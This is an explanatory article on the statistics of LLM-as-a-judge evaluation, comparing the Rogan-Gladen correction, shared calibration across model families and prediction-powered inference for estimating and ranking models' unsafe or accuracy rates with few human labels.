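The three terms in the brackets come from chance variation in the flagged rate, f and s. The correction divides any error in p − f by J, so the standard error grows as 1/J and the variance as 1/J². *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares two judges, with J values of 0.43 and 0.14, on answers from Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the terms in the brackets were the same for both judges, the weaker judge's corrected estimate would have about nine times the variance.

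In the running example, suppose the judge grades 10,000 of A's answers and people label another 500 as the calibration set, of which 40 are unsafe. The corrected rate has a standard error of 0.87 points, and about 86% of the variance comes from the calibration set. Unlimited test prompts would only reduce the standard error to 0.81 points. The judge still helps here, because the 500 human labels alone would give a standard error of 1.21 points.

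For rare harms, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate f, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out. If f is 2%, estimating it from a thousand labelled safe answers gives a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, which is more than twice a true unsafe rate of 0.2%.

Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee and colleagues instead use a later adjustment that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count, so a judge that made no mistakes on 20 answers doesn't get an error rate of zero. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration labels, the adjusted intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score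 almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

Lee and colleagues also propose a way to divide the labelling budget. Testers start with a pilot of, say, ten safe and ten unsafe answers, estimate the judge's error rates, and then aim for

m₁/m₀ ≈ [p/(1 − p)] × √[(1 − s)/f]

For model A, 500 labels would cover about 91 unsafe answers and 409 safe ones. With unlimited test prompts, this split gives a standard error of 0.78 points, compared with 0.94 for an even split. But testers don't know which answers are unsafe until someone has labelled them. Finding 91 unsafe ones by random sampling would take about 1,100 labels, and looking only among the answers the judge flagged would inflate the estimate of s.

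The correction isn't always worthwhile. Lee and colleagues show that a judge equally accurate on both kinds of answer must be more than about 85% accurate before its corrected verdicts can be more precise than the same number of human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition for the comparison they examined. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where judging was easier.

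### When the test differs from the calibration set

Calibration sets often contain a much larger share of unsafe answers than the test does, because testers want enough of them to estimate s. Lee and colleagues simulated this kind of difference, with a true accuracy of 50% on the test and between 25% and 75% in the calibration set. The Rogan-Gladen correction stayed unbiased, but the alternatives they compared it with, including the basic form of prediction-powered inference, did not.

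This is because s is a rate among the unsafe answers and f is a rate among the safe ones. Adding unsafe answers to a calibration set changes how many answers go into the estimate of s, but not the value being estimated. This requires that the judge's verdict depend only on the true label, or at least that everything else affecting it have the same distribution in both sets. Lee and colleagues state this assumption and name answer length, style and prompt type as factors that could violate it.

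Judge error that varies by model family violates this assumption. If the calibration set contains only A's answers and the judge has different error rates on B, the correction will be wrong for B no matter how many of A's answers people label. The result about changing test distributions therefore covers a change in how many answers are unsafe, but not a change in which model wrote them.

Hiding the model's name from the judge doesn't solve the problem, because the models' work still differs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of web-agent runs with expert labels, in which three judges recognised 84–88% of successes in the shortest third of runs but only 18–48% in the longest third. An agent that needs more steps to succeed would get credit for a smaller share of its successes, though the analysis doesn't show that length itself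 causes the errors.

Some researchers correct scores for one group with error rates measured on others. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a classifier to find pairs of similar points in human and AI peer reviews. The classifier's error rates were measured only on pairs with at least one AI point, but the paper also uses them to correct results for pairs where both points come from people. It calls the assumption that the rates still apply "plausible but untested".

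### Correcting one model with another's error rates

Let r be the reference model, on which testers measured the error rates, and let k be the model whose score they correct. The judge flags k's answers at the rate

pₖ = sₖθₖ + fₖ(1 − θₖ)

but testers calculate (pₖ − fᵣ)/Jᵣ. Subtracting the true rate θₖ leaves the bias:

[θₖ(sₖ − sᵣ) + (1 − θₖ)(fₖ − fᵣ)]/Jᵣ

The numerator is the family shift from the bias formula. Shared calibration doesn't remove it, and dividing by Jᵣ makes it larger whenever the judge is imperfect.

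In the running example, the judge has a false-positive rate of 2% on A and 6% on B, and it flags 10.2% of B's answers. Correcting this figure with the judge's error rates on A gives (10.2 − 2)/0.88 = 9.3%, although B's true rate is 5%. A's corrected rate equals its true rate of 8%, so the correction moves the measured gap (A minus B) from −1.16 points to −1.32, further from the true gap of 3 points. The judge's error rates on B would have given (10.2 − 6)/0.84 = 5%.

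When testers correct both models with the same error rates, f cancels and the corrected gap is the measured gap divided by J, as Fiedler shows. As long as J is positive, this correction can't change the models' order, so it can't fix a wrong ranking. Measuring the rates on B instead would give a gap of −1.38 points, and pooling labels from both models would give a gap in between.

Here is the example again with other false-positive rates on B. The true gap is 3 points throughout.

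| False-positive rate on B | Measured gap (points) | Corrected with A's rates | Corrected with each model's own rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.54 | 5.16 | 3.00 |
| 2% (same as on A) | 2.64 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 4% | 0.74 | 0.84 | 3.00 |
| 6% | −1.16 | −1.32 | 3.00 |
| 8% | −3.06 | −3.48 | 3.00 |

Dividing by J moves the measured gap away from zero. That usually helps if the gap has the right sign but is too small, although at 4% it recovers only a tenth of a point. If the gap is too large or has the wrong sign, the correction adds to the error.

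With 10,000 prompts per model and 500 labelled answers from A, the 95% interval for the shared-calibration gap runs from about −2.3 to −0.4 points. Because this interval excludes zero, testers who corrected the scores and computed a proper interval would still wrongly conclude that the safer model is significantly less safe.

Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents and applied a shared correction using the exact average error rates of the calibration population, so estimation error played no part. The corrected scores never produced the right ranking in 250 runs. The largest bias was 24.5 percentage points, and the 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time. Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict isn't a reliable fix either. If the judge is right 70% of the time on one kind of work and 30% on another, voting moves the two figures further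 apart.

Li tested shared calibration on real agents by measuring a judge's error rates on one agent and using them to correct another agent's scores. On the expert-labelled web-agent runs, the correction raised the average error in the comparison from 4.3 to 6.7 points and made 58% of comparisons worse. Noise in the estimated error rates can also make comparisons worse, so Li simulated judges with no differential error. For those judges, the correction left the average error about the same or slightly reduced it.

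The correction did much more damage on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of coding tasks, where Li corrected each new version of an agent with rates from the version before it. The average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. For a typical agent, the judges accepted roughly 40% to 66% of failed patches, which implies a J of about 0.2 to 0.4. The correction therefore multiplied any difference in error rates by 2.5 to 5.

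*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of language models that label online conversations, found a similar result when it corrected statistical patterns in the labels using error rates from 2,000 randomly chosen validation labels. In 56% of the 441 combinations of labeller and pattern, the correction moved the result further from the one obtained with human labels.

### Simulations of shared calibration

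Fiedler's simulations show when sharing error rates across models is worse than making no correction. The two simulated models differ by 5 points in true accuracy, and the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers.

In the first set, J on one model varies and J on the other is always 0.05 higher. The raw gap is always biased, but only slightly when the judge is very good. Even at moderate J, the 95% intervals from shared calibration contain the true gap too rarely, and shared calibration gets worse as J falls. Correcting each model with its own error rates avoids much of the bias, but the estimates are noisy.

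The second set fixes J at 0.3 on one model and raises it on the other. The bias from shared calibration grows steadily with the difference in J between the models. By the time that difference reaches 0.3, the shared correction is more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contain the true gap less often.

A worked example shows how this happens. Say the models are right 65% and 70% of the time, and testers correct both with error rates from the first model, where J is 0.3:

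| J on the second model | Raw gap (points) | Gap after shared correction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.35 | 2.5 | 8.3 |
| 0.40 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| 0.60 | 7.5 | 25.0 |

The correction is exact in the first row. In the second row, the raw gap is 2.5 points too small and the corrected gap is 3.3 points too large. In the last row, the second model's corrected accuracy is 90%. The raw scores do better because the shrinkage partly offsets the error caused by the difference in the judge's error rates. The correction removes the shrinkage and multiplies that error by 3.3. The point at which using shared error rates becomes harmful depends on the models' accuracy as well as on J.

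### Checking whether error rates can be shared

Fiedler recommends that testers report J for each model and the difference in J between the models (ΔJ), each with a confidence interval, before relying on a correction. If J is low, corrected estimates are unstable, and Fiedler advises making weaker claims instead of looking for a better formula. An interval for ΔJ well away from zero is a strong reason not to use the same error rates for both models.

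An interval for ΔJ that includes zero doesn't make shared calibration safe, because the interval may just be wide. In the running example, J is 0.88 on A and 0.84 on B, and with 500 labels from each model the interval for the difference would run from about −0.11 to 0.19. The diagnostic would not detect a problem, even though the judge has put the models in the wrong order. Fiedler saw this with real mathematics exam questions, where the intervals for ΔJ included zero but shared calibration reported a significant gap between two almost equally accurate models.

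Even when ΔJ is exactly zero, correcting B's score with A's error rates can give the wrong result, because s and f can rise together. Suppose the judge is stricter on B, with s = 0.94 and f = 0.06. J is 0.88 on both models, but the judge flags 10.4% of B's answers, and correcting this with A's rates gives 9.5%, almost double the true 5%.

For rare harms, comparing the false-positive rates directly is more informative. Most of the uncertainty in ΔJ comes from s, which hardly affects the gap, because testers estimate s from a few dozen unsafe answers. With the same 500 labels per model, the 4-point difference in f would have an interval of about 1.5 to 6.5 points, which excludes zero.

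*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes a more relevant test. It applies the borrowed calibration to labelled answers from the new model and checks whether the average difference from the human labels is zero. The calibration failed this test when GPT-4o-mini graded its own answers to coding problems, with an average difference of −0.065 (p = 0.006). In the running example, the average difference for B would be 4.3 points, about three standard errors from zero. A calibration that passes could still have a small bias, which could change the result of a close comparison.

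All these checks need human labels from both models, so sharing error rates saves much less labelling. Fiedler suggests that once testers have found stable error rates for a judge and a set of models, they can share them in later evaluations of those models. This doesn't extend to new releases. Li notes that some monitoring systems regularly re-grade a fixed set of labelled answers to check that a judge hasn't changed. This can't detect an error that appears only on a new model's answers.

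### The price of separate error rates

One way to keep a shared calibration set is to measure error rates for each kind of answer instead of each model. Lee and colleagues, for example, suggest separate rates for short and long answers. This works if the judge's error rates for each kind of answer are the same whichever model wrote it.

Ameur and colleagues simulated this with 48 groups, defined by run length, task type and number of tool calls. With 600 calibration labels, only 21% of the target agent's runs fell into groups with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 4,800 labels, 80% did, but the average error was still 7.7 points.

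Measuring s and f separately on each model avoids that assumption but produces wide intervals. Crayton corrected the scores for two prompt conditions, using separate error rates measured on 48 labelled answers from each condition. The correction reduced the measured difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. The reference labels gave a difference of 7.0 points, so the wide interval was warranted.

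Noise can also make a correct ranking wrong. Lee and colleagues ranked six models on Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the labelled comparisons for calibration. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the correction raised the share of trials with a fully correct ranking from 0% to 37%. With GPT-4.1, the correction lowered that share from 86% to 46%. When they used 40% of the comparisons for calibration, the correction raised GPT-4.1's share from 61% to 75%.

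The method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces the noise by estimating θ, s and f together and keeping s and f within ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This introduces a little bias, but mean squared error fell by up to about 9% compared with other methods that use a single pair of error rates. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

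In the running example, 500 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts for each model would give a corrected gap of 3 points, with a standard error of 1.59 and an interval from about −0.1 to 6.1. The estimate is centred on the right value, but the interval includes zero, so it doesn't quite establish which model is safer. The 1,000 human labels alone would give a standard error of 1.56, so the 20,000 judge verdicts, corrected this way, don't make the comparison any more precise.

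## Prediction-powered inference and a test of the corrections

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses human labels only to measure how far the judge's average is from the human average, then corrects the judge's scores by that difference. It doesn't need to estimate how often the judge misses unsafe answers or flags safe ones. In the running example, with 500 labels and 10,000 verdicts per model, the Rogan-Gladen correction was no more precise than the labels alone. PPI gives a more precise comparison from the same data.

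### The estimator

To estimate one model's true unsafe rate, testers take four steps:

1. The judge grades a large sample of the model's answers, which gives a flagged rate.
2. Human raters label a small random sample of the same model's answers, and the judge grades those too.
3. For each labelled answer, testers subtract the judge's verdict from the human label, and then they average the differences.
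4. They add this average to the flagged rate.

Let Y be the human label and Ŷ the judge's verdict, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. With N judged answers and n labelled ones, the estimate is

θ̂ = (mean of Ŷ over the N judged answers) + (mean of Y − Ŷ over the n labelled answers)

In the running example, the judge raises 57 false alarms in every 1,000 of B's answers and misses 5 unsafe ones, so its flagged rate for B is 5.2 points too high. The excess in a random sample of labelled answers is the same on average, and subtracting it lowers B's rate from 10.2% to 5%. For A, the excess is 1.04 points, so A's rate falls from 9.04% to 8%, and the gap between the models returns to 3 points.

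The correction works because the judge's verdicts, Ŷ, have the same expected value in both samples, so they cancel on average and leave only the average of Y. The estimate is therefore right on average however the judge behaves, even if it is harsh on one family, favours its own, or gives random verdicts. A bad judge only makes the estimate less precise. However, the labelled answers must be a random sample of the answers being scored, and the human labels must be right.

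*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) traces an equivalent method to 2018, when researchers used it to correct older text metrics such as BLEU. Those metrics matched human ratings so loosely that the method improved efficiency by only about 10%.

If testers correct one model with labels from another, the errors no longer cancel. Subtracting A's excess of 1.04 points from B's flagged rate gives 9.16%, above the true 5%. The correction leaves the gap at −1.16 points because it subtracts the same number from both scores.

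Borrowed labels would bias plain PPI even if the judge's error were uniform. With a false-positive rate of 2% on both models, the judge's excess would be 1.04 points on A and 1.40 on B, because B has more safe answers to misjudge. The Rogan-Gladen formula allows for this difference, but plain PPI doesn't. Fiedler shows that PPI can allow for it only by multiplying the judge's contribution by 1/J, which makes PPI the same as the Rogan-Gladen formula.

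### Weighting the judge's verdicts

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight, λ, that controls how much the verdicts count:

θ̂ = (mean of Y over the labelled answers) + λ × (flagged rate in the judged sample − flagged rate in the labelled sample)

With λ = 0, the verdicts drop out and only the human labels remain. With λ = 1, the formula is plain PPI.

The difference in the second bracket shows whether the labelled sample is typical. If the judge flags a higher share of answers in the labelled sample than in the large one, the labelled sample probably contains too many unsafe answers, and the formula lowers the estimate. Both flagged rates come from the same judge and the same model, so the difference averages zero and any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased. In practice, testers choose λ using the labelled sample, which makes the estimate only approximately unbiased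 when there are few labels.

The best λ depends on how much a flag tells testers about the true label. With a very large number of verdicts, it is

λ = (share of flagged answers that are unsafe) − (share of unflagged answers that are unsafe)

On A, 80% of flagged answers are unsafe, compared with 0.9% of unflagged ones, so the best weight is about 0.79. On B, the extra false alarms reduce the unsafe share of flagged answers to 44%, and the best weight is about 0.44. With 10,000 verdicts per model, both weights are slightly lower.

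This also explains why the Rogan-Gladen correction is imprecise. When it uses a model's own labels, it follows the same formula with λ = 1/J. For any useful judge, 1/J is at least 1, while the best weight is never more than 1, so the correction overadjusts for chance differences between the samples. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that plain PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples.

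Here are the methods applied to the running example, with separate labels for each model and 10,000 further judged answers from each:

| Method | λ on A and B | Standard error of the gap with 500 labels per model (points) | Labels per model for a 95% interval of ±3 points | Labels per model for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 and 0 | 1.56 | 517 | about 1,060 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.14 and 1.19 | 1.59 | 546 | about 1,260 |
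| Plain PPI | 1 and 1 | 1.37 | 395 | about 880 |
| Tuned PPI (PPI++) | about 0.8 and 0.4 | 1.06 | 232 | about 490 |

For human labels alone, the calculation is short. The labels have a variance of 0.08 × 0.92 on A and 0.05 × 0.95 on B, which add up to 0.1211. An interval of ±3 points needs a standard error of 3/1.96 = 1.53 points, and 0.1211/0.0153² is about 517. For plain PPI, the variance for each model is

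p(1 − p)/N + Var(Y − Ŷ)/n

The first term is small because N is 10,000. In the second term, Var(Y − Ŷ) is 0.026 on A and 0.059 on B, which gives 395 labels per model.

If the true gap is 3 points, a test with an interval of ±3 points would fail to find a significant difference about half the time, because the interval includes zero whenever the estimate falls below 3 points. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means detecting the gap in four tests out of five. This takes about twice as many labels.

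All of plain PPI's advantage comes from A. On B, Var(Y − Ŷ) is 0.059, while the variance of the human labels alone is 0.048, so adding the judge's verdicts at full weight makes the estimate of B less precise. In general, with plenty of verdicts, plain PPI is less precise than human labels alone whenever the best λ is below 0.5. Tuning avoids this by giving the verdicts on B less than half weight.

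With tuned PPI, the extra false alarms on B no longer bias the comparison, but they still increase the number of labels needed. If the judge's false-positive rate were 2% on both models, tuned PPI would need about 181 labels per model instead of 232.

Even an unlimited number of verdicts would lower the requirement only from 232 labels to 225. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) found a similar plateau when estimating the quality of search results from 30 labelled queries. Adding a judge's verdicts on 60,000 further queries reduced the standard error by 21%, and adding verdicts on 3,000 reduced it by nearly as much.

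Testers can often use fewer labels by giving both models the same prompts and labelling both answers to each. If the models tend to fail on the same prompts, part of the chance variation cancels when testers subtract one rate from the other. The figures in the table treat the two sets of answers as independent, so they don't include this saving.

### Stratification

A judge may be reliable on some prompts and poor on others. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, give the example of a judge that can tell whether an answer about the capital of France is correct but struggles to judge one about the best way to cook a hamburger. Their method sorts the answers into groups, or strata, and runs PPI in each one with its own λ. It then averages the results, weighting each stratum by its share of the answers.

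Stratification helps most when the judge's errors differ between strata. In one simulation where the judge's bias differed between the two halves of the data, ordinary tuned PPI was barely better than human labels alone, while the stratified version was much more precise. If the strata are alike, stratification gains nothing, but it doesn't reduce precision either as long as each stratum is labeled in proportion to its size.

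Testers can also put more labels where they are most useful. The ideal number of labels for a stratum is proportional to its share of the answers times the standard deviation of Y − λŶ within it. Fisch and colleagues estimate that standard deviation from the judge's own confidence, so a stratum where the judge is unsure gets more labels. On a dataset of summaries, 300 human ratings used this way were about as informative as 600 used alone.

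In the running example, the obvious strata are flagged and unflagged answers. Flagged answers are 9% to 10% of the total, but the judge is often wrong about them. With the ideal split, about 30% of A's labels and 43% of B's would go to flagged answers, and the ±3-point interval would require about 126 labels per model.

That number is too optimistic. Only 0.9% of A's unflagged answers are unsafe, and 88 of A's 126 labels would go to unflagged answers. In almost half of such samples, the raters would find no missed harm. The estimate for that stratum would then be zero, and the usual formula would give it a standard error of zero. The method's guarantees hold for large samples, and 126 labels are too few when harms are rare.

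### Ranking several models

With more than two models, testers need intervals that hold for all of them at once. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Yosef and colleagues (2024) apply PPI to every model and estimate how the errors in the scores vary together. They rank two models as tied if their intervals overlap.

One test of prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers, using each classifier's confidence in its own predictions as the judge. This self-grading invites more self-preference than any panel in a safety test. But PPI corrected each model's grades with that model's own human labels, so overconfidence couldn't bias the scores. PPI made the labels about 50% more informative, and the tuned version ranked the classifiers much more accurately than human labels alone.

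Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, report a range of possible ranks for each model. They use PPI to combine many pairwise comparisons by a judge with a few by people, and estimate how often people prefer each model to the others. This gives a joint confidence region for all the models' win rates. One model ranks above another if its win rate is higher everywhere in the region. If their win rates are equal at any point in the region, their order is undetermined.

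Suppose the region shows that model X beats model Z but can't separate model Y from either. X could then be first or second, Z second or third, and Y anywhere from first to third. With enough comparisons, these ranges contain the true ranks of all the models with at least the probability the testers choose, typically 95%. Chatzi and colleagues compared these ranges with ranges based only on the verdicts of GPT-3.5, Claude 3 or GPT-4. The judge-only ranges often contradicted human preferences.

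Both methods assume that testers decide in advance how to choose which answers people will compare. Public leaderboards often violate this assumption by sending more votes to new models or close contests. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends PPI to this case. It weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that the platform would have chosen that pair of models, so frequently compared pairs don't dominate the ranking.

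They also give every pair of models its own λ, so a judge that predicts human votes well for one pair and badly for another can have a large weight in the first comparison and almost none in the second. This is useful when a judge's accuracy depends on the model family. In experiments with synthetic data, the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

Rankings can be very uncertain. In October 2026, the top model on the mathematics leaderboard of Arena, a site that ranks models by human votes, had possible ranks from 1 to 29. Sargent and colleagues prove that a platform with an imperfect judge must still choose some pairs at random. Without some human votes on every pair, it can't check the judge's verdicts on the pairs it skips.

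### A limit on the savings

Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with the human labels on a share r of each model's answers, its score for any one model can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. Agreement alone therefore guarantees that the judge ranks two models correctly only when their scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 5 percentage points at 97.5% agreement.

In one of their examples, a judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing a model's answers with its own. Suppose every model under test is right wherever the judge is right, and also on some questions that the judge gets wrong. A model then disagrees with the judge only when the model is right and the judge is wrong. The best model disagrees most often and gets the lowest score, so the judge ranks the models in reverse order of accuracy.

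PPI can repair such a ranking, but only with enough human labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no verdicts and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method has a smaller variance than tuned PPI. Even with unlimited verdicts, the judge can make each label worth at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and human labels. For the judge in the running example, this factor is 3.3 on A and 1.6 on B.

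They then show that the factor can't exceed 2 if the judge agrees with people no more often than the model succeeds at its task. In a safety test, success means a safe answer. If the judge's error rate on a model's answers is at least as high as the model's rate of unsafe answers, the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed for that model.

B meets this condition. The judge is wrong on 6.2% of B's answers, and only 5% of them are unsafe. A judge that passed every answer would be wrong less often, even though it would catch none of the unsafe ones. On A, the judge is wrong on 2.6% of answers and 8% are unsafe, so the condition doesn't apply and the savings can be larger.

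When a harm is rare, the judge's verdicts barely reduce the number of labels testers need. If 0.2% of a model's answers are unsafe and the judge's false-positive rate is 2%, the reduction is at most about 7%. Judges must also become more accurate as models get safer, or the reduction shrinks. If a model's unsafe rate falls from 8% to 2% and the judge is still wrong on 2.6% of the model's answers, its verdicts can no longer cut the number of labels by more than half.

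Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor was often well below 2 and reached 2 or more only when the strongest judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor somewhat. In the earlier applications of PPI that they reviewed, the gain in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%.

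The proof doesn't rule out larger savings when an answer is much easier to judge than to produce, which may be the case in some safety tests. For example, a classifier can recognise a racial slur without being able to do much else. But judging whether instructions for making a chemical would work is probably as hard as writing them.

### Two models with known answers

Fiedler compared the corrections on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and chose two models for their similar performance, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The exam has an answer key, so the true gap between the models is known. The judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. Fiedler gave each judge a question and a model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and asked whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer.

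A random third of the questions served as the calibration set and the rest as the test set. For shared calibration, Fiedler used only the labels on Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma a new model with no labelling budget. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models. Rogan-Gladen with each model's own labels used twice as many.

These are the gaps in accuracy, Gemma minus Qwen, in percentage points:

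| Subject | Judge | True gap | Raw scores | Shared Rogan-Gladen | Rogan-Gladen, own labels | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | 4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | 14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | 13.7 |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 | 0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Law | Mistral Large | 2.6 | 2.5 | 12.6 | −13.0 | 1.1 |
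| Law | Gemma 4 | 2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | −5.6 | 1.0 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 1.2 | 9.3 | 20.8 | −7.3 | 4.4 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 95% intervals that contain the true gap | | | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Shared calibration moved the estimate further from the truth in all eight comparisons. PPI++ came closer than the raw scores in six. The two exceptions were law with Mistral Large and engineering with Gemma 4, where errors in the raw scores happened to cancel. In law, shared calibration turned an almost perfect 2.5 points into 12.6.

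The problem is clearest in biology. Gemma answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%, but Mistral Large scored them at 69.9% and 82.6%. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and it also accepted most of the wrong answers from both models. The 95% interval for the raw gap (Gemma minus Qwen) ran from −17.3 to −7.9 points, so an ordinary significance test would have led to the wrong conclusion that Qwen was better. Shared calibration also wrongly put Qwen ahead, by a larger gap.

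PPI++ ranked the two models correctly but overestimated the gap between them by a factor of about three. Its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points just missed the true gap, which was 4.8 points on the 478 test questions. Fiedler treats this as a sign that no estimator is safe when the judge is this poor. The published error rates suggest a more specific cause, which is that the gap was larger in the calibration set. They match a set of 239 questions on which Gemma got 193 right and Qwen 163, a gap of 12.6 points. Chance could plausibly explain the difference between the calibration and test gaps, which is about 1.6 standard errors if the two models' results are treated as independent.

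PPI++ largely reproduced the calibration result because Mistral Large's verdicts on Gemma's answers carried little information. Its J on those answers was only 0.09, so the formula for λ gives its verdicts a weight of at most about 0.07. The estimate of Gemma's accuracy therefore stayed close to the 81% in the calibration set.

With Gemma's own labels, the Rogan-Gladen correction weights the same verdicts by 1/J, or about 10.6. The judge accepted 72.8% of Gemma's answers in the calibration set and 69.9% in the test set. The correction turned this 2.9-point difference into about 31 points, and its interval for Gemma's accuracy ran from 0% to 100%. Its intervals contained the true gap in all eight comparisons, mainly because they were so wide.

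In mathematics, the true gap between the two models was only 0.3 points. The raw scores and shared calibration both showed a significant lead for Qwen, with either judge. The PPI++ estimates were within about a point of zero, with intervals from roughly −8 to 6 points. Those intervals don't show which model was better, which is the right conclusion for a gap this small. In law and engineering, the PPI++ intervals also included zero. With budgets like these, PPI++ mostly prevented false findings and was too imprecise to confirm small true gaps.

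Fiedler doesn't report an estimate from human labels alone, so we can't tell from the test how much the judges' verdicts added. They must have added very little for Gemma's biology answers. At a J of 0.09, the bound from Dorner and colleagues implies that the verdicts could reduce the number of human labels needed by less than 1%.

Self-preference doesn't explain these results. Gemma 4 had a lower J on the Gemma model than on Qwen in every subject, and its raw scores never overstated the Gemma model's advantage. In biology, it rejected a quarter of the Gemma model's right answers but only 2.5% of Qwen's. Mistral Large, from a third developer, rejected the same share of the Gemma model's right answers.

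The close match between the two judges suggests that something in the answers made them hard to accept. Gemma 3 may often have chosen the right letter after thin or faulty reasoning. Such an answer would be correct under the answer key, but a judge told to check the reasoning would be justified in rejecting it. Some of the measured "error" would then come from the difference between the judge's instructions and the key, which covers only the chosen letter.

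The test is also narrow. It included only one model from each family, so it can't show whether the judges misgrade Gemma models in general or only Gemma 3 12B. Each subject had a single split into calibration and test questions, so the eight comparisons aren't independent. The judges were also grading exam answers for accuracy, and roughly 30% to 77% of those answers were correct. In a safety test with few unsafe answers, false alarms would matter much more.

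## When human labels are scarce, selective or biased

The corrections need many accurate human labels on a random sample of the answers being scored. Safety tests often lack such labels, but testers can still calculate how large a difference in the judge's error rates between model families would overturn their ranking.

### How little 200 labels show

If people label 200 random answers from B, which is unsafe 5% of the time, the sample will contain about 10 unsafe answers. If the judge catches 9 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 0.90, with a standard error of about 0.095 and an exact 95% interval from 0.55 to almost 1. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 would take about 2,000 labels. For a model that is unsafe 0.2% of the time, about two out of three samples of 200 would contain no unsafe answers.

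The false-positive rate is easier to estimate because about 190 of the 200 answers are safe. Even so, testers need about 183 safe answers per model for a 50% chance of detecting the difference between 2% on A and 6% on B, and about 370 for an 80% chance.

When labels are scarce, it may be better to use them to grade the model directly than to measure the judge's error rates. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared direct grading with a Rogan-Gladen correction, which uses the measured error rates, for 56 pairs of judge and evaluated model on exam questions. The correction needed fewer labels in only 6 pairs, even with unlimited judge verdicts and an ideal split of the labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5, but correcting those verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as direct grading.

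### Labelling more of the flagged answers

Testers can find more unsafe answers with the same number of labels by sampling flagged answers more heavily. They must then weight each label by the number of answers it represents. Suppose the judge grades 10,000 of B's answers and people label 500:

| | Answers | Labelled | Answers per label | Unsafe answers found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,020 | 250 | 4.1 | 110 |
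| Unflagged | 8,980 | 250 | 35.9 | 1.4 |

About 22% of the labelled answers are unsafe, but the weighted total is 500 unsafe answers in 10,000, which matches the true rate of 5%. The standard error is about 0.55 points. Tuned PPI would need more than 1,000 random labels to get a standard error that small.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes this as a two-stage design, in which the judge grades everything and people label a subsample with probabilities that the testers set. Ameur and colleagues use the same kind of estimator:

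θ̂ = average over all answers of [m + (R/φ)(Y − m)]

Here m is the predicted chance that an answer is unsafe, given the judge's verdict and other known features. Y is the human label, φ is the probability that people label the answer, and R is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. R/φ averages 1, so m cancels out on average, as the judge's verdicts do in PPI. The formula requires φ to be above zero for every answer.

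In one simulation, labelling a random 12% of an agent's runs gave an average error of 1.8 to 2.0 points. Using error rates estimated for each kind of run from 4,800 labels on other agents' runs left an error of 7.7 points.

Weighted sampling can help a lot when errors are rare. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) estimated the error rates of ordinary classifiers by grouping cases and sampling suspicious ones more often within each group. For a digit classifier that was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way were about as informative as 900 random ones. For a credit model that was wrong 19% of the time, the gain was only about 1.4-fold.

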